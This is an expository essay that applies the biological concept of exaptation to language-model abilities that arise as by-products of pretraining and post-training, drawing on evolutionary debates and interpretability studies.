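# Exaptation as an analogy for AI capabilities that arise as by-products of training

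## What exaptation means in biology, and why biologists dispute it

In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that is useful in its present role but evolved for another role, or for none. Feathers are the standard example, since they probably kept small dinosaurs warm before birds used them to fly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the word to describe abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are built on next-token prediction, an idea that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls "astonishingly simple". Given a stretch of text, the model has to assign high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Developers first train the model on this task using enormous collections of books and web pages. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but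 does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent through further training on example answers or on rewards. People, including the developers, were surprised by how much models learn from pretraining. For example, models can work out what a character in a story falsely believes, though pretraining only trains them to predict the next token. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains this as indirect acquisition, in which a system learns to keep track of what a character knows because it needs to do so to predict what the character will say. The writers who borrow the term claim that such abilities are exaptations, related to text prediction roughly as flight is related to keeping warm.

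Exaptation is distinct from two related terms, emergent ability and latent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This definition concerns scale and leaves open what training built the ability for. A latent ability is one that a model's internals support but that the model seldom or never shows without further training or prompting. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "elicitation" for cases where post-training only makes behaviour within the model's reach more reliable.

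Writers apply "exaptation" to three things: a model's skills, the uses that people find for a model, and the ideas of AI researchers. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, applies it to the parts of a model that carry its skills. Bektursun froze the weights of Gemma 4 31B, a model that had seen only text, and scored 192 of its attention heads (components that determine which other tokens the model draws on at each step) for how strongly they pick out matching words in English sentences. Bektursun then used small trainable layers to connect the frozen part to tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits, and switched the heads off one at a time. A head counted as "exapted" if it ranked in the top 38 for matching words and switching it off did the most or second-most damage to performance on one of those tasks. Four heads met both criteria. In a robot-manipulation task, switching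 off one of the four cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while switching off a comparison head cut it to 47%. However, the four heads alone were not enough for any of the tasks.

The word "exaptation" can be used loosely. The entry *Exaptation in AI Development* in the *You On AI Field Guide*, an online encyclopedia, describes an engineer who builds a web feature with Claude, without ever having written that kind of code, as "exapting" a text predictor. The entry conflates an ability with somebody's discovery of it, and it leaves out post-training, in which developers do aim at helping users. The term has also been applied to research ideas. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), argues that ranking work by benchmark scores imposes an "exaptation tax", because ideas whose value would only show later are abandoned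 before then.

### Preadaptation, the older word

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined "exaptation" in a paper of 1982, *Exaptation—a missing term in the science of form*. The idea is much older. Darwin held that the swim bladder, which keeps a fish afloat, had become an organ for breathing, and Frenkel-Pinter, Petrov and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation and Exaptation*, cite this as an early case of co-option, the taking up of an existing trait for a new use. (Most zoologists now think the lung came first and the swim bladder later. That reverses the example without hurting the point.)

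In 1871 St. George Mivart objected that natural selection could not account for the "incipient stages of useful structures". Five per cent of a wing does not let a bird fly, so it was unclear why selection would favour the first stages of a wing. The Darwinian answer is that the early stages did some other job. Biologists came to call a trait a preadaptation if it happens to suit a role it does not yet play.

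The term "preadaptation" has long caused trouble because "pre-" suggests that evolution was preparing the trait for a later use. T. H. Frazzetta wrote in 1975 that he could produce "a wave of nausea" in some colleagues by using the word without immediately explaining it. Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, finds the word used in a separate sense in sources from the 1930s to the 1970s, as a name for the "lucky mutant" view, in which a mutation arises by chance and then spreads because it happens to help. This sense involves no change of function. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson complained that the early geneticists who held the view had solved the problem of adaptation by abolishing it.

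Simpson wanted to keep "preadaptation" for changes of role, according to *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Mayer, 2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. The anatomist Carl Gans thought the word's associations were too bad and proposed "protoadaptation" instead. Biologists still use "preadaptation". *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) defines it as a trait's potential to acquire a new adaptive function, which doesn't imply any foresight.

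### What Gould and Vrba proposed

Gould and Vrba wanted to drop the term "preadaptation", but they objected mainly to how biologists used "adaptation". They argued that biologists used the word in two senses without noticing, one based on a trait's history and the other on its present usefulness. George Williams, whose 1966 book they followed, called a trait an adaptation only if selection built it for the role it now plays. Walter Bock applied the word to any feature that helps an individual survive and reproduce in its environment, whatever the feature's origin.

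Darwin described a trait that is useful but, he argued, did not arise by selection for that use. The sutures, open seams between the bones of a young mammal's skull, help it through the birth canal and may be indispensable there. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have sutures too. Darwin concluded that sutures come from the laws of growth and that mammals have taken advantage of them. Bock would have called them a vital adaptation, while Williams would have rejected that term but had no other name for them.

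Gould and Vrba supplied one. They took "aptation" as the general word for any trait that contributes to fitness and sorted such traits by their history:

| How the trait arose | Name of the trait | Name of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present role | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection built it for another role, and co-option followed | Exaptation | Effect |
| Selection did not build it, and co-option followed | Exaptation | Effect |

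So the sutures are an exaptation, and easing birth is their effect. A potential exaptation not yet in use is a "preaptation", a term meant to replace "preadaptation". Feathers on a dinosaur that only ran were preaptations for flight, but biologists can identify them as such only in hindsight.

The last row of the table was the one they cared about. If every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else, they wrote, they would not have bothered with the paper, since the old concept already covered that case and only needed a better label. What had no name was the useful trait that started as a by-product, one that selection never favoured and that exists because of other traits. (Their word for a trait that contributes nothing to fitness is "nonaptation".)

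Repeated DNA shows how the gap affected biologists' reasoning. Sequences present in tens to hundreds of copies make up about a quarter of the genome in both fruit flies and humans. Some biologists explained them by their value for later evolution, because a spare copy of a gene is free to change while the original keeps working. Gould and Vrba agreed that the copies had this value but denied that it could explain why they exist, since a future benefit cannot cause anything in the present. They preferred a proposal from 1980 that some sequences multiply simply because they can, as long as the extra copies don't noticeably affect the body. The copies would then be by-products for the organism, and any that later became useful to it would be exaptations.

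They concluded from this that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects." By "randomly" they meant that a trait's later use is not among the causes of its origin, as with feathers, which first evolved for reasons other than flight. They compared the stock of traits open to co-option with mutation, which also supplies raw material without regard to need. The claim seems right as a statement about causes, and it nearly follows from the definition. But it does not settle whether an observer who knew a trait well could guess what it might turn out to be good for.

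### Feathers and hyenas

Gould and Vrba illustrated their terms with a common account of how birds came to fly, though they did not vouch for it. In it, feathers begin as an adaptation for keeping warm. A small running dinosaur then uses its feathered arms to knock down insects, which makes the feathers an exaptation for catching prey. Selection enlarges and rearranges the arm feathers for that purpose, and these changes are adaptations. The altered feathers happen to be useful in the air, so they are an exaptation for flight. Selection then alters feathers, skeleton and nervous control to suit flying. Such changes, which improve a co-opted trait in its new role, are called secondary adaptations.

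The series can continue with the black heron of Africa, which spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella and fishes in the shade. Its wings seem no different from those of related herons that do not do this, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The posture appears to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba counted it as an adaptation for fishing. The same behavior therefore involves both an exaptation and an adaptation, and whether "the wing" is one or the other depends on which feature and which role is meant.

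Some colleagues had told Gould and Vrba that a trait's evolutionary history cannot be recovered, whereas anyone can test what the trait does now. Gould and Vrba replied that biologists could still test current usefulness under the name "aptation", and that history is hard but not impossible to recover. They wrote that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle whether feathers first evolved for flight. Palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

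Female spotted hyenas are larger than the males and dominate them, and their genitals look almost exactly like a male's. The clitoris is as long as a penis and can become erect, and the labia are fused into a false scrotum. When hyenas meet after wandering alone, they stand head to tail, lift a hind leg, and sniff and lick each other's genitals. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred in 1972 that the female organ had evolved for this greeting, because he could not think of any other purpose for it.

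Gould and Vrba suggested a different order of events. Selection may first have favoured large, dominant female hyenas, made so by high levels of androgens, the hormones that masculinize a developing body. The odd genitals would have followed automatically, because the clitoris and labia are versions of the same organs as the penis and scrotum, and high androgen levels enlarge the clitoris and fuse the labia. The same thing happens in human girls whose adrenal glands secrete too much androgen. Hyenas would then have co-opted the genitals for the meeting ceremony.

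Gould and Vrba cited blood measurements that Racey and Skinner had published in 1979. Male and female spotted hyenas had the same androgen levels, and female fetuses had as much testosterone as adult females. In two related species, the females had much less than the males, did not dominate them and had ordinary genitals. This correlation fits the by-product account, but it also fits the reverse: selection could have favoured the genitals for their use in the ceremony, raised androgen levels to build them, and produced dominance as a by-product. Gould and Vrba admitted this, though they thought the reverse account was forced. Later experiments complicated both accounts. When researchers gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block androgens, the daughters still developed a penis-like clitoris, so something besides androgen must help to build it.

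The hyena is therefore a weaker example of exaptation than it seemed in 1982, but it is still a good example of the mistake Gould and Vrba criticized. Kruuk had inferred the trait's origin from its present use, and they thought he had missed the obvious alternative partly because biology had no word for it.

Gould and Vrba also applied the idea to the human brain. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, denied that it could have built the brain, because people in what he considered primitive societies had brains as good as his own and, he thought, no use for most of their powers. Darwin saw the flaw in this argument, which is that selection may build a brain for some set of tasks, and an organ that complex will then be able to do many others. Gould and Vrba claimed that most of what the brain now does for human survival is exaptation, but they offered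 no count to support such a sweeping claim.

### The dispute

In 1979, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had already used a comparison from architecture to attack the habit of seeing adaptations everywhere. Two round arches standing side by side under a straight course of masonry leave a roughly triangular space between them, called a spandrel. A builder cannot have the arches without it, but may decorate it so well that it looks like the point of the design. Fitch (2012) explains in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* that a spandrel in biology is a trait that exists because of how bodies develop, not because selection favoured it. It is one kind of by-product, and it becomes an exaptation if the organism later finds a use for it.

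Part of the later dispute was about the burden of proof. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that biologists should presume a trait is an adaptation until the evidence forces them to abandon that view. He imagined a strong chess player who secretly gives up certain moves as a handicap. The opponent can discover the handicap only by comparing the moves played with the best moves available, and Dennett thought biologists were in the same position. Fitch replies that everyone knows the aim of chess is to win, whereas biologists are arguing about what a trait is for. He adds that biologists can often observe the equivalent of the handicap directly, by studying how embryos develop and comparing related species. Darwin did this with the skull sutures, and he learned more by looking at birds and reptiles than he could have by reasoning about the ideal mammal skull.

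Dennett's other objection is that the term is redundant. Evolution hardly ever starts from nothing, so any adaptation, traced back far enough, began as something else. Every adaptation is then also an exaptation, and the new term distinguishes nothing. Mayer makes the same argument in his post, using penguins as his example. A penguin's flipper is a modified wing whose bones have become solid, flattened and knife-edged, and each of those changes is an adaptation for swimming. The wing was itself a modified foreleg. Mayer would simply call the whole series "sequential adaptation".

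Gould and Vrba anticipated part of this. They expected the history of any complex feature to be a mixture of adaptations, exaptations and secondary adaptations, and they thought biologists could in principle distinguish them. On their terms, the penguin's flattened bones are adaptations for swimming, as Mayer says, and the basic wing that made them possible is an exaptation. Up to this point the two sides differ mainly in vocabulary, and Mayer's is arguably simpler. His charge that the word leaves out history is harder to accept, because exaptation is defined entirely by a feature's history.

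The objection fails for the sutures. If Darwin was right, they did not begin as an adaptation for some other role, so "sequential adaptation" misdescribes them. Mayer's deeper complaint is about such cases. He thinks "exaptation" misleads because it suggests non-adaptive processes where there is only a chain of adaptations. That is a claim about how often useful traits begin as by-products, which an argument over terms cannot settle.

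*Exapting Exaptation* (Larson, Stephens and colleagues, 2013) raises a more practical problem. Most traits serve several purposes at once, and the balance among them varies by place and over time, so it is hard to say when a trait stops being an adaptation for one purpose and becomes an exaptation for another. Gould and Vrba did allow for overlap. In one of their examples, bone probably began as a store of phosphate and still is one, though it now also supports the body. But they gave no rule for how much secondary adaptation a co-opted trait can undergo before it simply counts as an adaptation for its new role, and on this point the criticism seems justified.

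Larson and colleagues also conclude that most evolutionary biologists have abandoned the term. They searched articles on evolutionary biology from 1993 to 2012 and counted, for each year, how many used a word beginning "exapt" for every hundred that used one beginning "adapt". Use was sporadic until 1997, and the ratio fell from then on (R² = 0.36, p = 0.015). The decline is real but noisy, and it rests on only 16 yearly points. The ratio would also fall if "adapt" became more common, and it doesn't count biologists who use the concept but call it "co-option". A year before their paper, Fitch described exaptation and spandrels as normal textbook biology. Frenkel-Pinter and colleagues were still using the word freely in 2022, for everything from feathers to single molecules such as citrate. The word has evidently survived in places, though only a minority use it.

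Larson and colleagues wanted to keep the term "exaptation". Historians of technology use it without trouble, for instance for the radar part that ended up in microwave ovens. Larson and colleagues attributed this to intention, because when somebody deliberately gives a thing a new job, both the old job and the new one are usually on record. They therefore proposed to call everything that blind selection produces "adaptation" and to keep "exaptation" for an unambiguous, intended reassignment of function, such as the coat colours that breeders selected in domestic pigs. This definition is clearer, but it excludes every natural example that the word was coined for, including feathers, sutures and hyenas. Larson and colleagues themselves point out the irony of bringing purpose back into a term that Gould and Vrba had invented to keep purpose out.

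Writers on AI have not taken up the proposal and use the word from the 1982 paper. Bektursun defines exaptation as the reuse of structures "selected for one function", and Lotfi and colleagues define it as the later importance of traits that evolved for another function. Both definitions leave out by-products, the case that Gould and Vrba thought justified having the word. The You On AI Field Guide is imprecise, but it does include by-products.

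## What next-token prediction selects for and what comes as a by-product

To tell an adaptation from an exaptation, one has to know what selection favoured. In pretraining that is a single number, the loss. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of N tokens the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

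With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and zero if the model was certain of it.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new text. Over many steps, this strengthens any internal machinery that helps predict the text, while machinery that doesn't affect the loss gets no push either way.

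Suppose the training text contains "347 + 285 = 632", and treat 632 as a single token for simplicity. A model that guesses evenly among the 1,000 whole numbers below 1,000 has a loss of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, on that token. A model that can add, and gives 632 a probability of 99%, has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Memorizing sums would help much less, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and the next sum will probably be a new one. So if the text contains enough sums, training selects for the ability to add, even though no one specified it as a goal.

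A partial skill also reduces the loss. A model that gets only the last digit right has narrowed 1,000 candidates to 100, which saves 3.3 bits. Mivart's objection that the first stages of a wing would be useless therefore hardly applies here.

A model's skill at addition is an adaptation to prediction, because it lowered the loss on training text. When a shopkeeper has the model total an invoice, the same skill is an exaptation, since it arose through training for prediction and the shopkeeper has co-opted it for bookkeeping. Other skills never lowered the loss on any training text and exist only because of mechanisms that did. These are true by-products, the case Gould and Vrba cared about most, and they too become exaptations once somebody finds a use for them.

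The line between an adaptation and a by-product is not always sharp. If the sum 347 + 285 never occurred in the training text, getting it right never lowered the loss. It would still be odd to call the correct answer a by-product, because training selected the same procedure for getting other sums right. The clearest by-products are skills that work on a kind of input the training text did not contain.

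### Side effects that prediction needs

Nolfi calls abilities that are acquired indirectly a "side effect" of maximizing something else. He compares the skills of language models to those of robots that began to communicate when researchers selected them for foraging, and of a robotic hand that became dexterous while training on a Rubik's cube. He also compares them to walking and flying, which he says evolved as side effects of molecules replicating themselves.

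Biologists, however, regard flying as a standard example of an adaptation. By "side effect" Nolfi means that nothing rewarded the skill directly, but the skill could still have earned plenty of reward indirectly. His own example, keeping track of what a character knows, improves predictions, so it is an adaptation to prediction even though it surprised the developers. Whether a skill is a by-product depends on what the loss favoured, regardless of what the developers intended.

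Nolfi adds that a skill is less likely to develop the more indirectly it is linked to prediction. He thinks such skills developed anyway because prediction error is a reliable measure of skill, because written language is more predictable than a robot's physical surroundings, and because there is so much text. He also expects prediction training to produce only abilities that the human writers had. This seems too strict, because a text may give a large number followed by its prime factors. The writer could have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but the model has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is much harder.

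Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, used evolution to answer the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which imitate text without understanding it. Even if all organisms do is maximize fitness, the best way to do so turned out to include seeing and flying. Chalmers argued that the best way to minimize prediction error may similarly be to have a model of the world. For instance, a good model of the New York subway helps a lot in predicting talk about it. This argument, too, treats the capacities as adaptations. It also assumes that training will produce a world model rather than some simpler trick that predicts as well, and Chalmers accepted that whether current language models have world models is an empirical question.

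In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) defend the claim in their title by arguing that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its maker has altered it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that it is still just a water displacer. In Gould and Vrba's terms, both products are exaptations in their new roles, but only Play-Doh has secondary adaptations. Grzankowski and colleagues compare chatbots to Play-Doh because developers optimize them after pretraining to answer questions. By the same reasoning, a base model that somebody uses for bookkeeping is like WD-40 and is still just a next-token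 predictor, because its developers have not optimized it for bookkeeping.

Another of their arguments also applies to base models. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict next tokens, so next-token prediction alone cannot explain why only the second can tell you how to whisk an egg. A defender of the phrase could correctly reply that the two systems were trained on different text, but this concedes that what training selects for depends on the text as much as on the loss.

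The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, go further and propose that we stop describing training as learning. They consider it a very fast form of evolution, in which prediction error is the selection pressure, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and the archive of human text is the environment. One of their examples comes from Dutch, where speakers can shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das" in "dat is goed" ("that is good"), but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). No parent teaches a child the difference. On their account, a model comes to respect this limit because configurations that violate it predict human text less accurately. They call the result convergent evolution, because models and people arrive at the same grammar by different routes.

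Their own definition of evolution fits pretraining badly. It requires "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations", whereas the training program calculates each step to lower the loss, and there is normally one model rather than a population. These differences matter less for the question of origins, because gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection about how people will later use a skill.

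Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also suggest a test that could reveal a by-product. Some constructions are practically absent even from trillions of words, yet native speakers agree about whether they are grammatical. If a model judged them correctly, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro would take that as evidence that it had learned real grammar. This ability would also be a by-product of learning the grammar of more common sentences, since it would hardly ever have lowered the loss itself.

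### Origin and scale

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found that writers on AI use "emergence" for three different things: sharp improvements as models grow, abilities that nobody specifically trained the model to have, and internal world models. The first is unrelated to exaptation, as addition shows. On a test of three-digit sums, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. This makes addition a standard example of an emergent ability, even though it is an adaptation to prediction. A by-product could also improve smoothly with size.

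Abilities that arise without specific training are closer to exaptations, but they include both addition, which lowers the loss, and skills that never lowered it. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for cases with evidence that the network has reorganized itself so that a simpler description of it suffices, much as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. Such evidence would show how an ability works inside the model, but not whether the ability was ever needed for prediction.

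### Selecting on one task and testing on another

The most direct way to find a by-product is to select for only one thing and then test for another. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) did this on a computer with metabolic networks, the sets of chemical reactions by which a cell turns food into its own substance. Biochemists knew of more than 5,000 such reactions, and any one organism uses a fraction of them. They started from the network of the bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly changed its reactions at random, requiring only that the network could still make all 63 essential building blocks of the cell with glucose as its sole carbon source. They collected 500 such networks and tested each one on 49 other carbon sources.

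Of these networks, 96% could also support life on at least one other source, and the average was 4.86 others. These additional sources varied from network to network, with up to 44 different ones across the sample. Barve and Wagner then repeated the procedure for each of the other 49 sources. Networks selected for acetate could support life on an average of 9.75 others, compared with 0.27 for those selected for adenosine. Networks with more reactions had more by-products, and a network was more likely to support life on a new source if it was chemically similar to the one the network already used.

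Barve and Wagner set the selection criterion themselves, so nobody has to reconstruct the history. But they counted potential exaptations (Gould and Vrba's preaptations) in simulated cells. They also assumed that a cell can take in every nutrient, and if it cannot, there will be fewer potential exaptations. They do cite a living example. Researchers evolved the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* to grow better on the sugar xylose, and it came to use another sugar, arabinose, just as efficiently.

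The simulations also don't show how often nature has taken this route. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* describes another route, in which each added reaction is immediately useful in some environment and later serves as a stepping stone. In the laboratory, *E. coli* that had evolved to use one new nutrient adapted much more easily to a second. Reactions co-opted in this way are still exaptations, although they first evolved as adaptations.

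The same design works for language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used models trained on text to compress pictures and speech. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor by using about −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p, so the size of the compressed file measures the loss. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B compressed fragments of greyscale photographs to 48.0% of their original size and fragments of recorded speech to 21.0% (these are from the full results; the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, which was designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The Chinchilla figures exclude the size of the model itself, which would make the compressed pictures 140 times as large as the originals. Chinchilla is therefore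 impractical as a compressor for data on this scale, but that doesn't affect the question of where the ability came from.

Delétang and colleagues attributed the compression of photographs to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. This ability lowers the loss on ordinary text, where names, phrases and layouts recur, so it is an adaptation to prediction, and compressing photographs is a by-product. The training data may have included a few images or sounds encoded in web pages, though Delétang and colleagues thought this unlikely. Small models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the pictures when used to compress them, so text prediction does not always produce this by-product. However, those models had at most 3.2 million weights, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of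 more varied training text.

Later work has made the result look more modest. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, note that the earlier tests used 8-bit audio, a quality so low that hardly anyone distributes it. They ran Llama-2-7B, another text-trained model, on 12 sets of recordings, most of them at higher quality. FLAC compressed 11 of the sets more than Llama did, but Llama still made every set smaller, by factors of 1.07 to 1.80, so it had learned something about sound from text. The gap between a by-product and an adaptation was widest on Beethoven's piano sonatas. Llama compressed them by a factor of 1.33 and FLAC by 1.69, while a model that Long and colleagues trained on audio, with about one-eightieth as many weights as Llama, reached 7.94.

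### When the expected skill does not come

Select-and-test experiments can also give negative results. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were accurate, even for systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics in order to predict orbits, it should have learned this task quickly. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed with the sample of data.

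Johannes Kepler predicted orbits almost perfectly by fitting ellipses, long before Newton explained them. If ellipses or some cruder rule predict a planet's next position well enough, learning about forces would reduce a model's loss very little. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, which Chalmers had used as evidence for world models. When they adapted Othello models to new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The original task had only required the models to predict legal moves.

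Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples. Their model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, because Newton's laws require only recent positions, while an ellipse is easier to fit to a long stretch of orbit. So what a model learns on the way to good predictions depends on its design as well as on the loss, just as spandrels in biology depend on how a body develops.

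### Removing the training data

AI researchers can retrain a model under changed conditions, whereas palaeontologists cannot rerun the evolution of dinosaurs in a world where warmth was no advantage to see whether feathers would still appear. To test whether a model learned addition from the sums in its training text, researchers could delete every sum and retrain the same model from scratch. If the retrained model could not add, the sums were probably responsible. If it still could, addition in that model would be a by-product of machinery it had developed from other text. The experiment would be difficult in practice because training a large model twice is expensive, and because sums are hard to remove completely when they also appear in recipes, football scores and bank statements.

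Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, a study of where visual abilities in language models come from. They trained 16 models of the same size on only one kind of text each, instead of deleting one kind. The kinds included computer code, mathematics, law, food and the arts, and each model was trained on 30 billion tokens. They then attached to each model a component that turns images into input, trained all 16 in the same way on captioned pictures and visual questions, and compared the results.

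On tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best models had been trained on either text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or text that describes the visible world, such as writing about art and food. From this and further experiments, Han and colleagues concluded that visual reasoning comes mainly from reasoning-heavy text, whereas the ability to perceive what is in a picture comes more broadly from many kinds of text. Pictures did not contribute to the loss during text training, so any head start the text gave the models was a by-product of learning to predict it. But every model had some training on pictures before the test, so the experiment measures how well text prepares a model to see and does not show that text alone teaches it to.

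Han and colleagues then worked out a mixture of text to give a model better visual abilities, and tested it in a training run of a trillion tokens. The loss was still ordinary next-token prediction, but the text had been chosen partly for the model's later use on visual tasks. By Gould and Vrba's account, an exaptation's later use is never among the causes of its origin.

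## Post-training as co-option of abilities already in the model

In post-training, developers deliberately put what a model learned from text to other uses. Gould and Vrba's terms fit the stages fairly easily. A latent ability in a base model is a preaptation, putting it to use is co-option, and training that then improves it in the new role is secondary adaptation. The stages overlap more than they do in the feather example. Someone who draws out a base model's ability with a clever prompt co-opts it without changing it, but post-training adjusts the model's weights, so it usually co-opts an ability and alters it at the same time.

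### Imitation and reward

Developers have two main methods of post-training. One is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect worked examples and train the model to predict them token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. This is called distillation if a stronger model wrote the examples. For instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write long solutions and trained smaller models on them.

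The other method, reinforcement learning (RL), needs no worked solutions, only a way to check answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem and a program marks each one. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for such training, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common version of the method, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

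$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ and σ_r are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number to prevent division by zero. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. So this kind of RL, like natural selection, can only favour what already occurs.

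### What reasoning models reuse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often abandon one approach partway through and try another, which researchers call backtracking. Base models seldom do this. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) uses steering vectors to look for the origins of backtracking.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations as the model writes, to change its behaviour. To find one, they average the activations in passages that show the behaviour and subtract the average over all passages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a steering vector for backtracking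 makes a reasoning model backtrack more, and subtracting it makes the model backtrack less.

Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on R1's solutions. They collected 300 of its chains of thought and had GPT-4o mark where the reasoning backtracked. They took activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points to capture what leads up to backtracking. They then computed one vector from the reasoning model's activations and another from base Llama's activations on the same text.

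The vector from base Llama made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made base Llama backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So base Llama already represented something that the reasoning model uses as a cue for backtracking, though base Llama did not use it that way. The base vector did not work simply by making words such as "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents a more abstract concept, but they did not identify it.

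This resembles the biological cases more closely than a latent ability would. Training connected a direction already present in base Llama to a new behaviour, backtracking. Base Llama had no hidden habit of backtracking that a push could release. However, Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model and found only some of the mechanism. The direction was often active when no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. They present the result mainly as proof that such reuse can happen.

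Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's skill a base model could reproduce with steering. They used nine pairs, each with a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models came from RL, four from distillation and one from both. For each pair, they sorted the sentences of the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, and trained a steering vector to push the base model towards each kind. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

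On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and the RL-trained models, but only 11% of the gap for the distilled models, where the individual results average nearer 8%. The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models that were made from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and scored about equally well. On a standard set of 500 problems, the hybrid closed 60% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 15% for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also adds new ones. If so, an RL-trained model is rather like the black heron, which fishes with an ordinary wing held in a new posture.

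The hybrid got a lot of help, since a finished reasoning model chose when to apply the vectors and which kind of step to prompt. But the vectors mattered too, because when Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random ones of the same size, the base model did worse than it had unaided. They also accept that the low figure for distilled models may reflect a weakness of their vectors rather than new mechanisms in the models.

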